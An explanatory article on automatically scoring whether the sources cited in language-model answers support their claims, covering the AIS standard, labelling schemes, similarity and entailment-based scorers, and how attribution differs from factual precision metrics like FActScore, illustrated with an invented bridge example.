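# Automatic scoring of whether cited sources support a language model's answers, and how it differs from factual precision metrics such as FActScore

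## Claims, sources, support and truth

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Many products built on these models now attach citations to their answers, as links or numbered markers that point to web pages, papers or other documents. Citations let a reader check the answer against something other than the model. They can also mislead, because a cited source may contain none of what the answer attributes to it, or may contain it and be wrong.

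An attribution score measures how far the passages that an answer cites support its claims. A factual precision metric, such as FActScore, disregards the answer's citations and instead splits the answer into short facts and reports the share supported by a body of text the evaluator chooses, such as Wikipedia. Both are automatic metrics that report a percentage of supported statements, so they are easy to confuse, but an answer can score high on one and low on the other.

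In this field, a claim is a checkable statement in an answer, either a whole sentence or part of one. The source passage is the text that the answer cites for the claim. The passage supports the claim if, read in context, it establishes every part of the claim. Researchers have written a formal standard for this relation.

### How citations get into an answer

A model can write a reference from memory, but early chatbots did this badly. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that ChatGPT gave correct or partly correct answers about half the time, but only 14% of the references it suggested existed.

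Most systems now search for sources. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes an arrangement called retrieve-then-read, in which a search component finds a few passages relevant to the user's question. A model then reads them, writes an answer and picks a passage to support it. Google's documentation for its Gemini models describes a more flexible version. The model first decides whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs one or more queries, then uses the results to write an answer with inline citations.

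A system can also write the answer first and look for evidence afterwards. Bohnet and colleagues built systems that do this. The model answers without searching, then the system combines the question and answer into a new query and cites the best-scoring passage that contains the answer. That passage played no part in producing the answer but may still support it, because support depends on the content of the claim and the passage, not on how they were paired.

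Research systems most often retrieve sources before writing. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found 126 approaches that draw on outside text. Of these, 58% retrieve before writing, 18% look for evidence afterwards, and 4% retrieve while writing. In the remaining 20%, the user supplies the documents.

Answers can contain unsupported claims whether citations are produced during or after drafting. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, by Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), two expert annotators found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of answers when the system added or checked citations after drafting, and in 69% when the model wrote text and citations together. Nearly all the methods ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gap may differ for stronger models.

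### Why people cannot check every citation

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach more than 2 billion people (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*). Every claim in them is meant to be traceable to a page that the system retrieved, but few readers check. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. Of the AI summaries these people saw, 88% cited three or more sources, but users clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits.

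Some of that is no doubt due to people who wanted a quick answer and had no reason to question it. But the rate stays low even when people are asked to check answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references. The sample is tiny, but people's reports of their own habits are consistent with this result. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents verified chatbot answers some of the time, and just 14 people always did.

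Checking every citation in a long report is impractical even for a diligent reader. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) asked a literature-review tool from the Allen Institute for AI ten questions, twice each. The tool took roughly two to four minutes per report, and the reports contained between 35 and 113 in-text citations. At two minutes per citation, checking them all would take over an hour for the report with the fewest and nearly four hours for the one with the most.

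Researchers can pay people to check whether sources support claims in a sample of answers. Li and colleagues put the typical price of annotating one example (a question, an answer and a reference) at about $1. Xu and colleagues had 98,020 claims to verify in their audit of AI Overviews, and at that price one human verdict per claim would have cost nearly $100,000. This expense has led to interest in automatic scorers, which replace the human reader and which researchers test against a smaller set of human labels.

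### Three questions about one claim

An evaluator can check whether a claim is true, whether the passage cited for it supports it, and whether anything the system retrieved supports it, including material the answer doesn't cite for that claim. This last property is usually called groundedness.

To judge support, a scorer needs only the claim and the cited passage. To judge groundedness, it needs everything the system was given, which an outsider often cannot see. To judge truth, it needs a standard outside the answer. No scorer can check the world directly, so evaluators use a knowledge source, such as an encyclopedia or a set of search results, as a proxy. Bohnet and colleagues consider it an advantage that attribution deliberately avoids judging factuality, which is hard for all but the simplest questions. Readers can see the source and decide how far to trust it.

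In real reports, a claim can be true even when its cited source doesn't support it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on investment research, describes a report that put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion. Other sources confirm the figure, but the page cited for it never existed. Another report cited a real and relevant page that contradicts its claim. It said that the UK's competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the authority's own case page gives the date as 3 November.

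Support and groundedness also often differ. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied "deep research" systems, in which several models search the web, pass notes to one another and write a long cited report. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the model that puts the report together. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that the material it had received did not fully support. In the rest, the material did support the sentence, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the sentence relied on notes that had no citation. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with human labels on 76% of a 50-sentence sample, so the split is approximate.

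Some evaluators now judge support and truth separately. The checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, requires one verdict on the citation, using only the sources originally cited, and another on the fact, using all the evidence available. A true claim with a useless citation therefore scores well on fact and badly on citation. A measure's name does not reliably show which of the two it assesses. For example, the "answer correctness" of Saxena and colleagues, described above, concerns support, because annotators compared claims with the evidence provided.

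### The Veldon Bridge

An invented example keeps the questions apart. A user asks about the Veldon Bridge, and the system retrieves three passages:

- Passage 1: "The Veldon Bridge opened in 1931, replacing a ferry."
- Passage 2: "Ada Renn designed the Veldon Bridge."
- Passage 3, from a travel blog: "The Veldon Bridge is 400 metres long."

The model writes an answer of five sentences.

| Sentence | Text | Cites |
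|---|---|---|
| S1 | It opened in 1931 and was designed by Ada Renn. | Passages 1 and 2 |
| S2 | It is 400 metres long. | Passage 3 |
| S3 | It has been listed since 1988. | Passage 1 |
| S4 | It replaced a ferry. | Nothing |
| S5 | It closed in 2004. | Passage 2 |

("Listed" means that the bridge has legal protection as a historic structure.) The evaluator has an encyclopedia that the system never saw. According to its entry, the bridge opened in 1931, replaced a ferry, was Renn's design, is 340 metres long, has been listed since 1988 and still carries traffic. Suppose that the encyclopedia is right on every point. The sentences then fall out like this:

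| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Its citation supports it | S1 | S2 |
| Its citation does not support it, or it has none | S3, S4 | S5 |

S1 needs both of its passages, since passage 1 doesn't name the designer and passage 2 doesn't give the date. S2 accurately repeats the travel blog it cites, but the blog's figure is wrong by 60 metres, so comparing S2 with its citation would not reveal the error. S3 is true, since the bridge is listed, but passage 1 doesn't support it because it mentions only the opening date and the ferry. S5 is both unsupported and false, since passage 2 is about the designer and the bridge is still open.

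S3 and S4 are in the same cell but have different problems. Passage 1 establishes that the bridge replaced a ferry, so S4 is grounded and lacks only a citation. None of the three passages mentions listing, so S3 is ungrounded, and the model either reproduced the date from its training or guessed correctly. A developer would fix S4 by adding the citation but would need a new search for S3. S1 and S2 are also grounded, and S5 is not.

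### What people mean by "hallucination"

Writers use "hallucination" for a failure on any of the three questions. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe how the word's meaning changed in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Machine translation researchers first used it for output unrelated to the text being translated. In summarization, it came to cover anything in a summary that the original document does not support, even if it is true. Later, as models began answering questions without a document to work from, it came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong.

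These senses can lead to opposite judgments of the same answer. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

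Which of the Veldon Bridge sentences are hallucinations depends on the definition. If a hallucination is a false statement, S2 and S5 are hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues use the word only for statements that the system's inputs do not fully support, so S3 and S5 count but S2, which gives the wrong length, does not. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, counts an answer as hallucinated if it is false or if the source it cites does not support it, so S2, S3 and S5 all count. The study classes S4 as incomplete instead, because a true statement with no citation makes no false assertion about a source.

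The *HalluLens* benchmark (2025) proposes reserving "factuality" for agreement with established knowledge and "hallucination" for inconsistency with the user's input or the model's training data. The distinction is sensible, but it makes whether S3 is a hallucination depend on whether the training data included the listing date, which few evaluators can find out.

This loose usage matters commercially. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", but *Hallucination-Free?* points out that this could be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. "Grounded" is also ambiguous. *Hallucination-Free?* uses it for answers based on the right law, while computer scientists usually use it for answers that stick to the documents supplied, good or bad.

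### Precision, recall and F1

Three standard measures appear throughout this literature. Suppose people read 100 claims and find 20 of them unsupported. An automatic scorer checks the same 100 and flags 25 as unsupported, 15 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of the flags that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of the unsupported claims that the scorer found, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Flagging more readily usually raises recall, because the scorer misses fewer unsupported claims, but lowers precision, because it raises more false alarms. Flagging less readily usually has the opposite effect.

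F1 combines them into one number, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a scorer can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A scorer that flagged all 100 claims would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The ordinary average of those is 60%, while F1 is 33%.

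When applied to answers, "precision" and "recall" have different meanings depending on what the evaluator counts. Hirsch and colleagues define citation recall as the fraction of claims that their cited sources support. Saxena and colleagues start from a reference list of correct citations and use the same term for the fraction that the system produced. Factual precision is the share of an answer's facts that the knowledge source supports. It doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer that stated only that the Veldon Bridge opened in 1931 would have perfect precision if the source supported that date, even though it would give the user very little information.

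## When a passage supports a claim

An attribution score adds up verdicts on individual claims, and people will reach different verdicts unless they agree on what support means. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) proposed the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) standard. It covers anything a model writes about the outside world, and later studies of cited answers have adopted or adapted it.

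A passage supports a claim if a reader could accurately put "according to the source" in front of the claim. For example, "According to passage 1, the Veldon Bridge opened in 1931" is accurate. Passage 1 contains nothing about listing, so it does not support the claim that the bridge has been listed since 1988.

### The two-stage procedure

Annotators first decide whether they can understand the claim in its context. "It replaced a ferry" is clear in an answer about the Veldon Bridge, although a reader who saw only that sentence would not know what "it" was. "The other one opened earlier" would be unclear even in context, because the conversation mentions only one bridge, so annotators could not tell what to check against a source.

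If the claim is clear, annotators decide whether the source supports all the information in it. Even in a long sentence, one unsupported detail makes the answer "no". Bohnet and colleagues, who used an early version of the standard, asked raters a yes-or-no question for each stage. An answer counted as attributable if most raters said yes to both, and a system's score was the share of test questions with attributable answers.

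Unclear claims seem to be more common in some collections of answers than in others. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called CAQA by generating questions, answers and citations from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. Annotators found 2 of 400 CAQA examples unclear, compared with 24 of 300 in a sample from ALCE, an older benchmark for answers with citations.

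Rashkin and colleagues tested AIS on four datasets, two of conversational question answering, one of summaries and one of text written from tables, and concluded that the approach worked. Hu and colleagues measured agreement on a more detailed judgment with four possible labels. Their three annotators, all co-authors, agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 on CAQA and 0.75 on the ALCE sample. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

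They still leave a fair number of disputed claims. Hu and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three annotators agreed, which left 300 of 398 clear examples in one set and 215 of 276 in the other. That implies the annotators were unanimous on a little over three-quarters of the clear examples. Scorers tested on these sets are therefore judged on claims that people find relatively easy to assess.

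*VERISCORE* (2024), which introduced a factual precision metric, examined nine claims on which annotators had disagreed. Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as misreading a name. Others arose because annotators interpreted the wording differently, the claim was too long and complex to verify easily, or the evidence supported the claim only through an intermediate step of reasoning. Training annotators better might prevent the mistakes, but it probably wouldn't resolve the differences over wording and inference.

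### What each set of labels can record

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to turn into a percentage, but it groups very different failures together. Researchers have proposed several finer schemes. Raters in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) could mark a citation as giving full, partial or no support, or as both supporting and refuting the statement. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttrScore, which sorts claims into attributable, extrapolatory (the source has too little information to confirm the claim) and contradictory. CAQA's labels are supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant.

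The table applies these labels to five claims that all cite passage 1, "The Veldon Bridge opened in 1931, replacing a ferry."

| Claim | AIS | Degree of support | AttrScore | CAQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931. | Yes | Full | Attributable | Supportive |
| It opened in 1931 and was designed by Ada Renn. | No | Partial | Extrapolatory | Partially supportive |
| It has been listed since 1988. | No | None | Extrapolatory | Irrelevant |
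| It opened in 1935. | No | None | Contradictory | Contradictory |
| It opened in 1935, replacing a ferry. | No | Supports but also refutes | Contradictory | Contradictory |

Raters who record only the degree of support give the same label to the listing date, which passage 1 omits, and to the 1935 opening, which passage 1 contradicts. Yue and colleagues object because the two errors call for different responses. A user who knows that a source contradicts the answer has a reason to distrust the answer, whereas missing information may only mean that the system cited the wrong page. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of summaries for analysts, avoids this problem by having annotators rate the support as full, partial or none, then separately record whether the passage refutes the statement.

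AttrScore has the opposite weakness. It gives a sentence with nine supported details and one unsupported detail the same label as a sentence whose citation is irrelevant. This matters because partial support is common. Hu and colleagues examined 234 answers from a system built on Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023. The citations fully supported 44.4% of the answers and partly supported 24.8%, while 10.7% had contradictory citations and 12.0% had irrelevant ones. The rest had other problems, such as incomplete answers. Partial support made up about half of the citation errors.

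CAQA's scheme separates all these failures, but people find some of its categories hard to tell apart. A passage can be on topic and still be labelled "irrelevant". Hu and colleagues give that label to a passage about the television series *Jersey Shore* that an answer cites for the date of the final episode, because the passage doesn't contain the date. Their annotators often confused "irrelevant" with "partially supportive", and the published examples suggest why. For the claim that Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, a passage that lists Ledger in the cast without naming his role counts as partial support, but a passage that describes what Patrick does without naming the actor counts as irrelevant. Both passages contain part of the claim and lack the link between actor and role, so it is hard to see why they should get different labels.

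*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) uses a score instead of categories. Annotators receive a Wikipedia sentence already split into smaller claims. For each claim, they select up to three sentences from the cited source that give the strongest evidence for or against it, and rate how well that evidence supports it. The score captures degrees of support, but reporting the percentage of supported claims still requires a cut-off.

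### Claims that depend on several passages

Sentence S1 in the Veldon Bridge example gives the opening date and the designer, and cites one passage for each. It passes only if the rater considers the two passages together. Raters for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* judged each citation separately and then recorded whether the citations jointly gave full support, so S1 would pass. Yue and colleagues treated each citation as a separate example, so S1 would receive two "extrapolatory" verdicts, even though the two passages together support the whole sentence.

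Splitting S1 into two claims, one about the date and one about the designer, would solve this. It does not always work. Hu and colleagues distinguish four ways in which citations can support an answer:

- Single: one citation is enough.
- Union: each citation independently supports part of the answer, as in S1.
- Intersection: the citations share an entity that satisfies several conditions. If one passage names Ada Renn as the designer of the Veldon Bridge and another names her as the designer of a nearby viaduct, together they support the claim that the same person designed both.
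- Concatenation: the citations form a chain. One of the CAQA answers is that Pashto and Dari are the official languages of Mohammad Najibullah's country. One citation identifies Najibullah as a former president of Afghanistan, and the other gives Afghanistan's official languages.

Neither citation about Afghanistan establishes the claim, or any smaller part of it, by itself. A rater who considers one passage at a time will therefore reject the claim no matter how finely the sentence is split.

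Generating such examples automatically has its own risks. To illustrate intersection, Hu and colleagues use an answer that names Steve Jobs as the designer of both the Macintosh 128k and the NeXT computer. But this answer should fail under AIS, because the first citation names Jerry Manock as the Macintosh's designer and mentions Jobs only as someone Manock worked with.

Cited passages can also conflict. Suppose an answer says the bridge is 400 metres long and cites both the travel blog, which gives that figure, and an encyclopedia, which gives 340. It is accurate to attribute the 400-metre figure to the blog, but not to both sources. A rater who looks for at least one supporting passage will accept the claim, but one who considers the citations together should reject it. Rejecting it seems better, because the answer omits the disagreement between its sources. An answer that said "sources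 give its length as 340 or 400 metres" would be supported.

### Hard cases with a single passage

Some claims follow from a passage only with the help of arithmetic or general knowledge. For example, an answer might cite passage 1 for the claim that the Veldon Bridge turned 90 in 2021. The passage contains neither 90 nor 2021, but few readers would object to the citation, because they can subtract 1931 from 2021 themselves.

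The same kind of reasoning can show that a citation contradicts a claim. Hu and colleagues describe an answer stating that England last reached the World Cup quarterfinals in 1990. The citation mentions a semifinal in 1990 and a fourth-place finish in 2018. This contradicts the answer, because a team must get through the quarterfinals to finish fourth, but a rater who doesn't know that may be reassured by the matching date. Deciding how much knowledge to assume is difficult in technical subjects. Hu and colleagues' annotators sometimes lacked the expertise to judge a claim and looked for shared keywords instead.

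A claim can also be more specific than its source. "The Veldon Bridge opened in May 1931" goes beyond passage 1, which gives only the year. In an example from Yue and colleagues, an answer states that people in the early 1800s believed ketchup could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhea. The quoted source describes one doctor who recommended tomatoes for these conditions and published recipes for ketchup pills, but it gives no date and doesn't show that the belief was widespread. The annotators labelled the answer extrapolatory.

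A source usually still supports a claim that is less specific than it is. For example, a source that gives May 1931 supports a claim that gives 1931. But leaving out a condition can make a claim broader than its source, as when a source recommends a drug for patients with kidney disease and the answer recommends it for everyone. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims backed by verbatim quotes, calls this "scope inflation". The first step in its labelling instructions is to check whether the quote makes the claim's point at all. If it doesn't, the claim is an "unsupported addition", even if the quote is on a closely related topic. Only a claim that exaggerates a point in the quote counts as inflated.

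In the same instructions, "strength inflation" covers dropped hedges, such as when a source reports that a chemical may cause headaches and the answer states that it does. The answer fails the AIS test because the source reports only a possibility. People don't always notice or mind such changes. For example, one of the disagreements in *VERISCORE* concerned "can" in a claim and "could" in the evidence. Usual labels such as "partial support" also fit the error badly, because they suggest that information is missing when the answer has exaggerated the certainty of information that is there. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) therefore treats overstated certainty, scope or exclusivity as a separate kind of error from claims that evidence cannot verify. CAQA's method of creating errors leaves out dropped hedges because it deletes or replaces facts without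 changing how certain they sound.

Reported speech raises a similar problem. Suppose an answer claims that a bridge was unsafe and cites a newspaper article that reads, "The mayor said that the bridge was unsafe." The article supports only a claim about the mayor's opinion, and the mayor may be wrong. If the article instead read, "Engineers confirmed that the bridge was unsafe," the citation would be fair, because by using "confirmed" the journalist presents the danger as a fact.

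### Strict and permissive readings

Support can be read strictly, so that every word of a claim must follow from the passage, or permissively, so that a claim also passes if a reasonable reader would infer it. AIS has elements of both. It requires support for all the information in the claim, but it uses the everyday phrase "according to the source", which people apply to paraphrases and obvious inferences as well as exact restatements. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* suggested the same phrase to its raters and told them to use their best judgment.

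Researchers in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, have studied how people handle this choice. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) found that annotators tend to accept a statement that adds a minor detail to an otherwise implied one. Most people accepted one statement which added that the information was "said in the report", although the original text mentioned no report and so did not strictly imply the statement. These additions often appear in modifiers or parentheses, where they are easy to overlook. Inattention may explain some of the verdicts, but the annotators had passed several rounds of screening. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that annotators can bring different assumptions to the same pair of texts and reach different but reasonable conclusions.

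The best argument for a permissive reading is that no passage spells out everything it conveys. Yue and colleagues give the example of an answer stating that Rockstar Games has not officially announced a release date for GTA 6. The source predicts a release in late 2024 and adds that "there is no official confirmation". The annotators labelled the answer attributable, though a strict rater could object that the lack of confirmation for one estimate doesn't rule out an announcement of some other date. A reader who followed the citation would hardly feel misled. Rejecting such claims would penalize ordinary paraphrase and favor systems that copy their sources word for word.

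Defenders of a strict reading can reply that most readers never open the source, so they rely on every detail of the claim. What counts as a reasonable inference also varies with the rater's knowledge and patience. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* found that annotators tended to accept statements that shared many words with the original text, even when the statements did not strictly follow from it. A permissive rule allows more of these superficial matches. Small differences in wording can also matter a great deal in medicine, where changing "may consider" to "should" turns an option into an instruction.

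Raters can settle much of the dispute by asking whether the claim could be false while the passage was true. If the bridge opened in 1931, it must have turned 90 in 2021, so a passage can support a claim that follows from it by arithmetic. Claims that drop a hedge are unsupported, because a chemical that "may cause" headaches might turn out not to cause them. The test doesn't settle cases like GTA 6.

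Evaluators need to specify in their guidelines whether a claim counts as supported when it requires a modest inference from its source, because the decision can change a score considerably. If an answer has 100 claims, of which 60 restate their sources, 15 require a modest inference and 25 have no support, it scores 60% on a strict reading and 75% on a permissive one.

### Why AIS does not ask whether the source is right

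Under AIS, S2 passes because it matches the travel blog it cites. A rater who knows that the bridge is 340 metres long, not 400, must still pass S2.

This rule is partly practical. Bohnet and colleagues point out that without a source, raters would have to search for evidence themselves, which is difficult and sometimes impossible. Researchers could instead list the correct answers in advance, but any list will leave out some good ones, because people word the same answer differently, interpret the question differently or hold different opinions about it. When the system supplies a passage, the rater only has to compare two texts.

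The rule also allows for real disagreement. If historians dispute who designed a bridge, two answers can name different people and both pass, each with its own source, and raters don't have to decide who is right. The drawback is that AIS treats a simple error the same way as a respectable minority view. An answer that takes 340 metres from the encyclopedia gets the same verdict as one that takes 400 metres from the blog, so choosing the better source doesn't improve a system's AIS score.

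## How a scorer reaches a verdict

An automatic scorer does the job of the AIS rater. It takes a claim and a passage and returns either a label, such as "supported", or a number that the evaluator turns into a label. Most scorers are entailment models, checkers trained for this task, or general language models prompted to act as judges. Researchers often compare these with simple measures of text similarity.

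In the Veldon Bridge answer, S1, "It opened in 1931 and was designed by Ada Renn," cites passage 1 for the date and passage 2 for the designer. S3, "It has been listed since 1988," cites passage 1, which mentions only the opening and the ferry. A good scorer accepts S1 and rejects S3. Many scorers process one sentence at a time and can't resolve "it," so this example replaces "It" with "The Veldon Bridge" in both sentences.

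### Similarity baselines

The simplest scorer counts the words that two texts share. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

| Claim | Compared with | Words in both | Words in either | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Passages 1 and 2 | 9 | 15 | 0.60 |
| S3 | Passage 1 | 3 | 14 | 0.21 |
| The Veldon Bridge opened in 1935, replacing a ferry. | Passage 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |

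A cut-off of 0.5 gives the right verdict on S1 and S3. But the claim with the wrong opening year scores highest because it differs from passage 1 by only one word, so any cut-off low enough to accept S1 also accepts that claim.

Embedding similarity depends less on exact wording. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives texts with related meanings similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore instead gives each word an embedding that reflects the surrounding text, matches each word in the claim with the most similar word in the passage, and averages the similarities. Both methods can score "inaugurated" as close to "opened", but they also tend to score 1935 as close to 1931. BERTScore then averages that small difference with eight near-perfect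 matches.

These measures track topic more than support. Most of the words in a sentence establish what it is about, while support may depend on one number, a "not", or who did what to whom. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 metrics on 11 datasets, including one of sentence pairs that use nearly the same words in different roles. In the first sentence of one pair, Tommy Lee produces some tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays the drums; in the second, Beinhorn produces and Lee plays the drums. On this dataset, word overlap reached an AUROC of 0.51, BERTScore 0.78 and an entailment model 0.86. AUROC is the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.50.

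Similarity works better when the task depends on topic. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, gave scorers a sentence from an answer and a pool of passages. Some passages belonged to the same question as the sentence, and others belonged to different questions but shared many words with the passages from the right one. Embedding similarity ranked a passage from the right question first 93% of the time, compared with 78% for word overlap and 59% for an entailment model. The order reversed on VitaminC, a dataset in which small edits determine whether a source supports a claim. The similarity measures had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.63 on it, while models trained to judge support had at least 0.81.

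A scorer can sometimes reach the right verdict from topic alone. On LFQA, a set of long answers to everyday questions, BERTScore reached 0.91 and one entailment model only 0.53. Ding and colleagues could not isolate the cause. One possible explanation is that LFQA pairs some questions with randomly selected documents, as Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) note in *MiniCheck*. A measure of topic would detect those mismatches easily.

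### Entailment models

An entailment model estimates whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The evaluator supplies the passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Most of these models return three probabilities that add up to 1. The invented figures below show what a good model should return.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
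| Passages 1 and 2 | S1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Passage 1 | S1 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Passage 1 | S3 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Passage 1 | It opened in 1935. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The evaluator then sets a threshold, often 0.5, and counts the claim as supported if the entailment probability reaches it. This gives the right verdict in every row. It also merges "neutral" with "contradiction", so a claim the source doesn't settle and a claim it contradicts both count as "unsupported".

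#### AutoAIS and the TRUE model

AutoAIS uses an entailment model to apply the AIS standard. Bohnet and colleagues ran it on a version of T5, a Google language model, with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). They fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained an existing model further, on six datasets:

- SNLI and MultiNLI contain general sentence pairs with entailment labels.
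- SciTail contains pairs made from science questions.
- FEVER contains claims with evidence for or against them from Wikipedia.
- PAWS contains the pairs with similar words and different roles.
- VitaminC contains facts that one version of a Wikipedia sentence supports and another refutes.

PAWS and VitaminC are particularly useful because they target the errors that similarity measures miss.

The input is a single string. According to the model card for a copy of the model, Hugging Face's *t5 xxl true nli mixture 2*, the string consists of the label "premise:" and the passage, followed by "hypothesis:" and the claim. The model outputs "1" for entailment or "0" for no entailment. AutoAIS accepts the claim if the model assigns "1" a probability of at least 0.5. S1 should score near 1 if the premise contains both passages, and S3 should score near 0.

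The name "TRUE model" can refer to two models. Honovich and colleagues' paper, *TRUE*, uses an entailment model trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset whose examples people wrote to fool existing models. Google later released *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*, which was trained on the six datasets above instead of ANLI. Its files take up about 45 gigabytes, so it needs a large graphics processor or several smaller ones. The size does help, as the 11-billion-parameter version of the ANLI model in *TRUE* had an average AUROC nearly five points higher than a much smaller version.

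#### Long passages

Entailment models learn mostly from short texts, while a cited page can contain hundreds of sentences, and this mismatch can lead to wrong verdicts. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) gave an entailment model a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support. The model put the probability that the document entailed the whole summary at 0.91.

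Their remedy was to compare every document sentence with every summary sentence. The entailment probabilities for the same example were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
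| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest number in each column. For a claim c and document sentences d₁ to dₙ:

support(c) = max [P(entailment | d₁, c), …, P(entailment | dₙ, c)]

The unsupported sentence now stands out at 0.04. (SummaC then averages the three maximums to score the whole summary.)

A scorer that takes the maximum correctly rejects S3, since nothing in passage 1 entails it. But it wrongly rejects S1, because neither passage alone entails the whole sentence and the maximum stays low. Laban and colleagues recognize this problem for summary sentences that combine several document sentences.

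A maximum also becomes less reliable as documents get longer. Suppose each irrelevant sentence has a 1% chance of getting a high score by mistake, and the mistakes are independent. A page of 100 irrelevant sentences then has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake, which is enough for an unsupported claim to pass. The other version of SummaC reduces this risk by using all the scores for a claim. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small trained layer converts the counts into a single number.

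Whether splitting helps depends on how the model was trained. With a model trained only on MultiNLI, Laban and colleagues raised accuracy from 57% to 70% by splitting documents into sentences. When the training data also included VitaminC, splitting made almost no difference. Length remains a problem even for stronger models. Honovich and colleagues found that their three best metrics, including SummaC, which was designed for long texts, all got worse on sources longer than about 200 words.

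AlignScore divides the source into larger chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the answer into sentences, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). A model then estimates the probability that each chunk supports each sentence, and AlignScore keeps the highest probability for each sentence. The model's training data comes from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, fact verification and paraphrase detection. If the evaluator joins passages 1 and 2, both fit in one chunk, so S1 can pass. A claim can still fail if its evidence is split between two chunks.

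In another approach, one model writes questions that the claim answers, a second model answers them from the passage, and the scorer compares the two sets of answers. For S1, the questions would be about the opening year and the designer, and the answers from passages 1 and 2 would match the claim's. For S3, one question would be about the listing date, which isn't in passage 1. In *TRUE*, the best of these methods performed about as well as the entailment models. They are slower, though. In *SummaC*'s tests, question-based methods handled 20 to 40 documents per minute, compared with about 430 for SummaC.

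### Trained checkers

Ordinary entailment data doesn't closely resemble the sentences that language models write, which often contain several facts. Tang and colleagues give the example of an interview summary that says some airlines consider weather and labor problems to be beyond their control, "but experts disagree." In the interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one. To detect the error, a checker has to separate the two excuses and combine several remarks from the interview.

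Tang and colleagues designed MiniCheck's training data to require both skills. One of their methods starts with a claim and creates documents to go with it. Applied to S1, it would work as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts: the bridge opened in 1931, and Ada Renn designed it.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, so that only the pair together establishes it. For the date, these might be "The bridge opened in the same year as the railway station" and "The station opened in 1931."
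3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all four sentences in its own words but doesn't state the conclusions. This passage supports S1.
4. GPT-4 writes more passages, each with one of the four sentences missing. Without the station's opening date, for example, a reader can't work out when the bridge opened. GPT-4 also checks that the remaining information doesn't establish the fact some other way.
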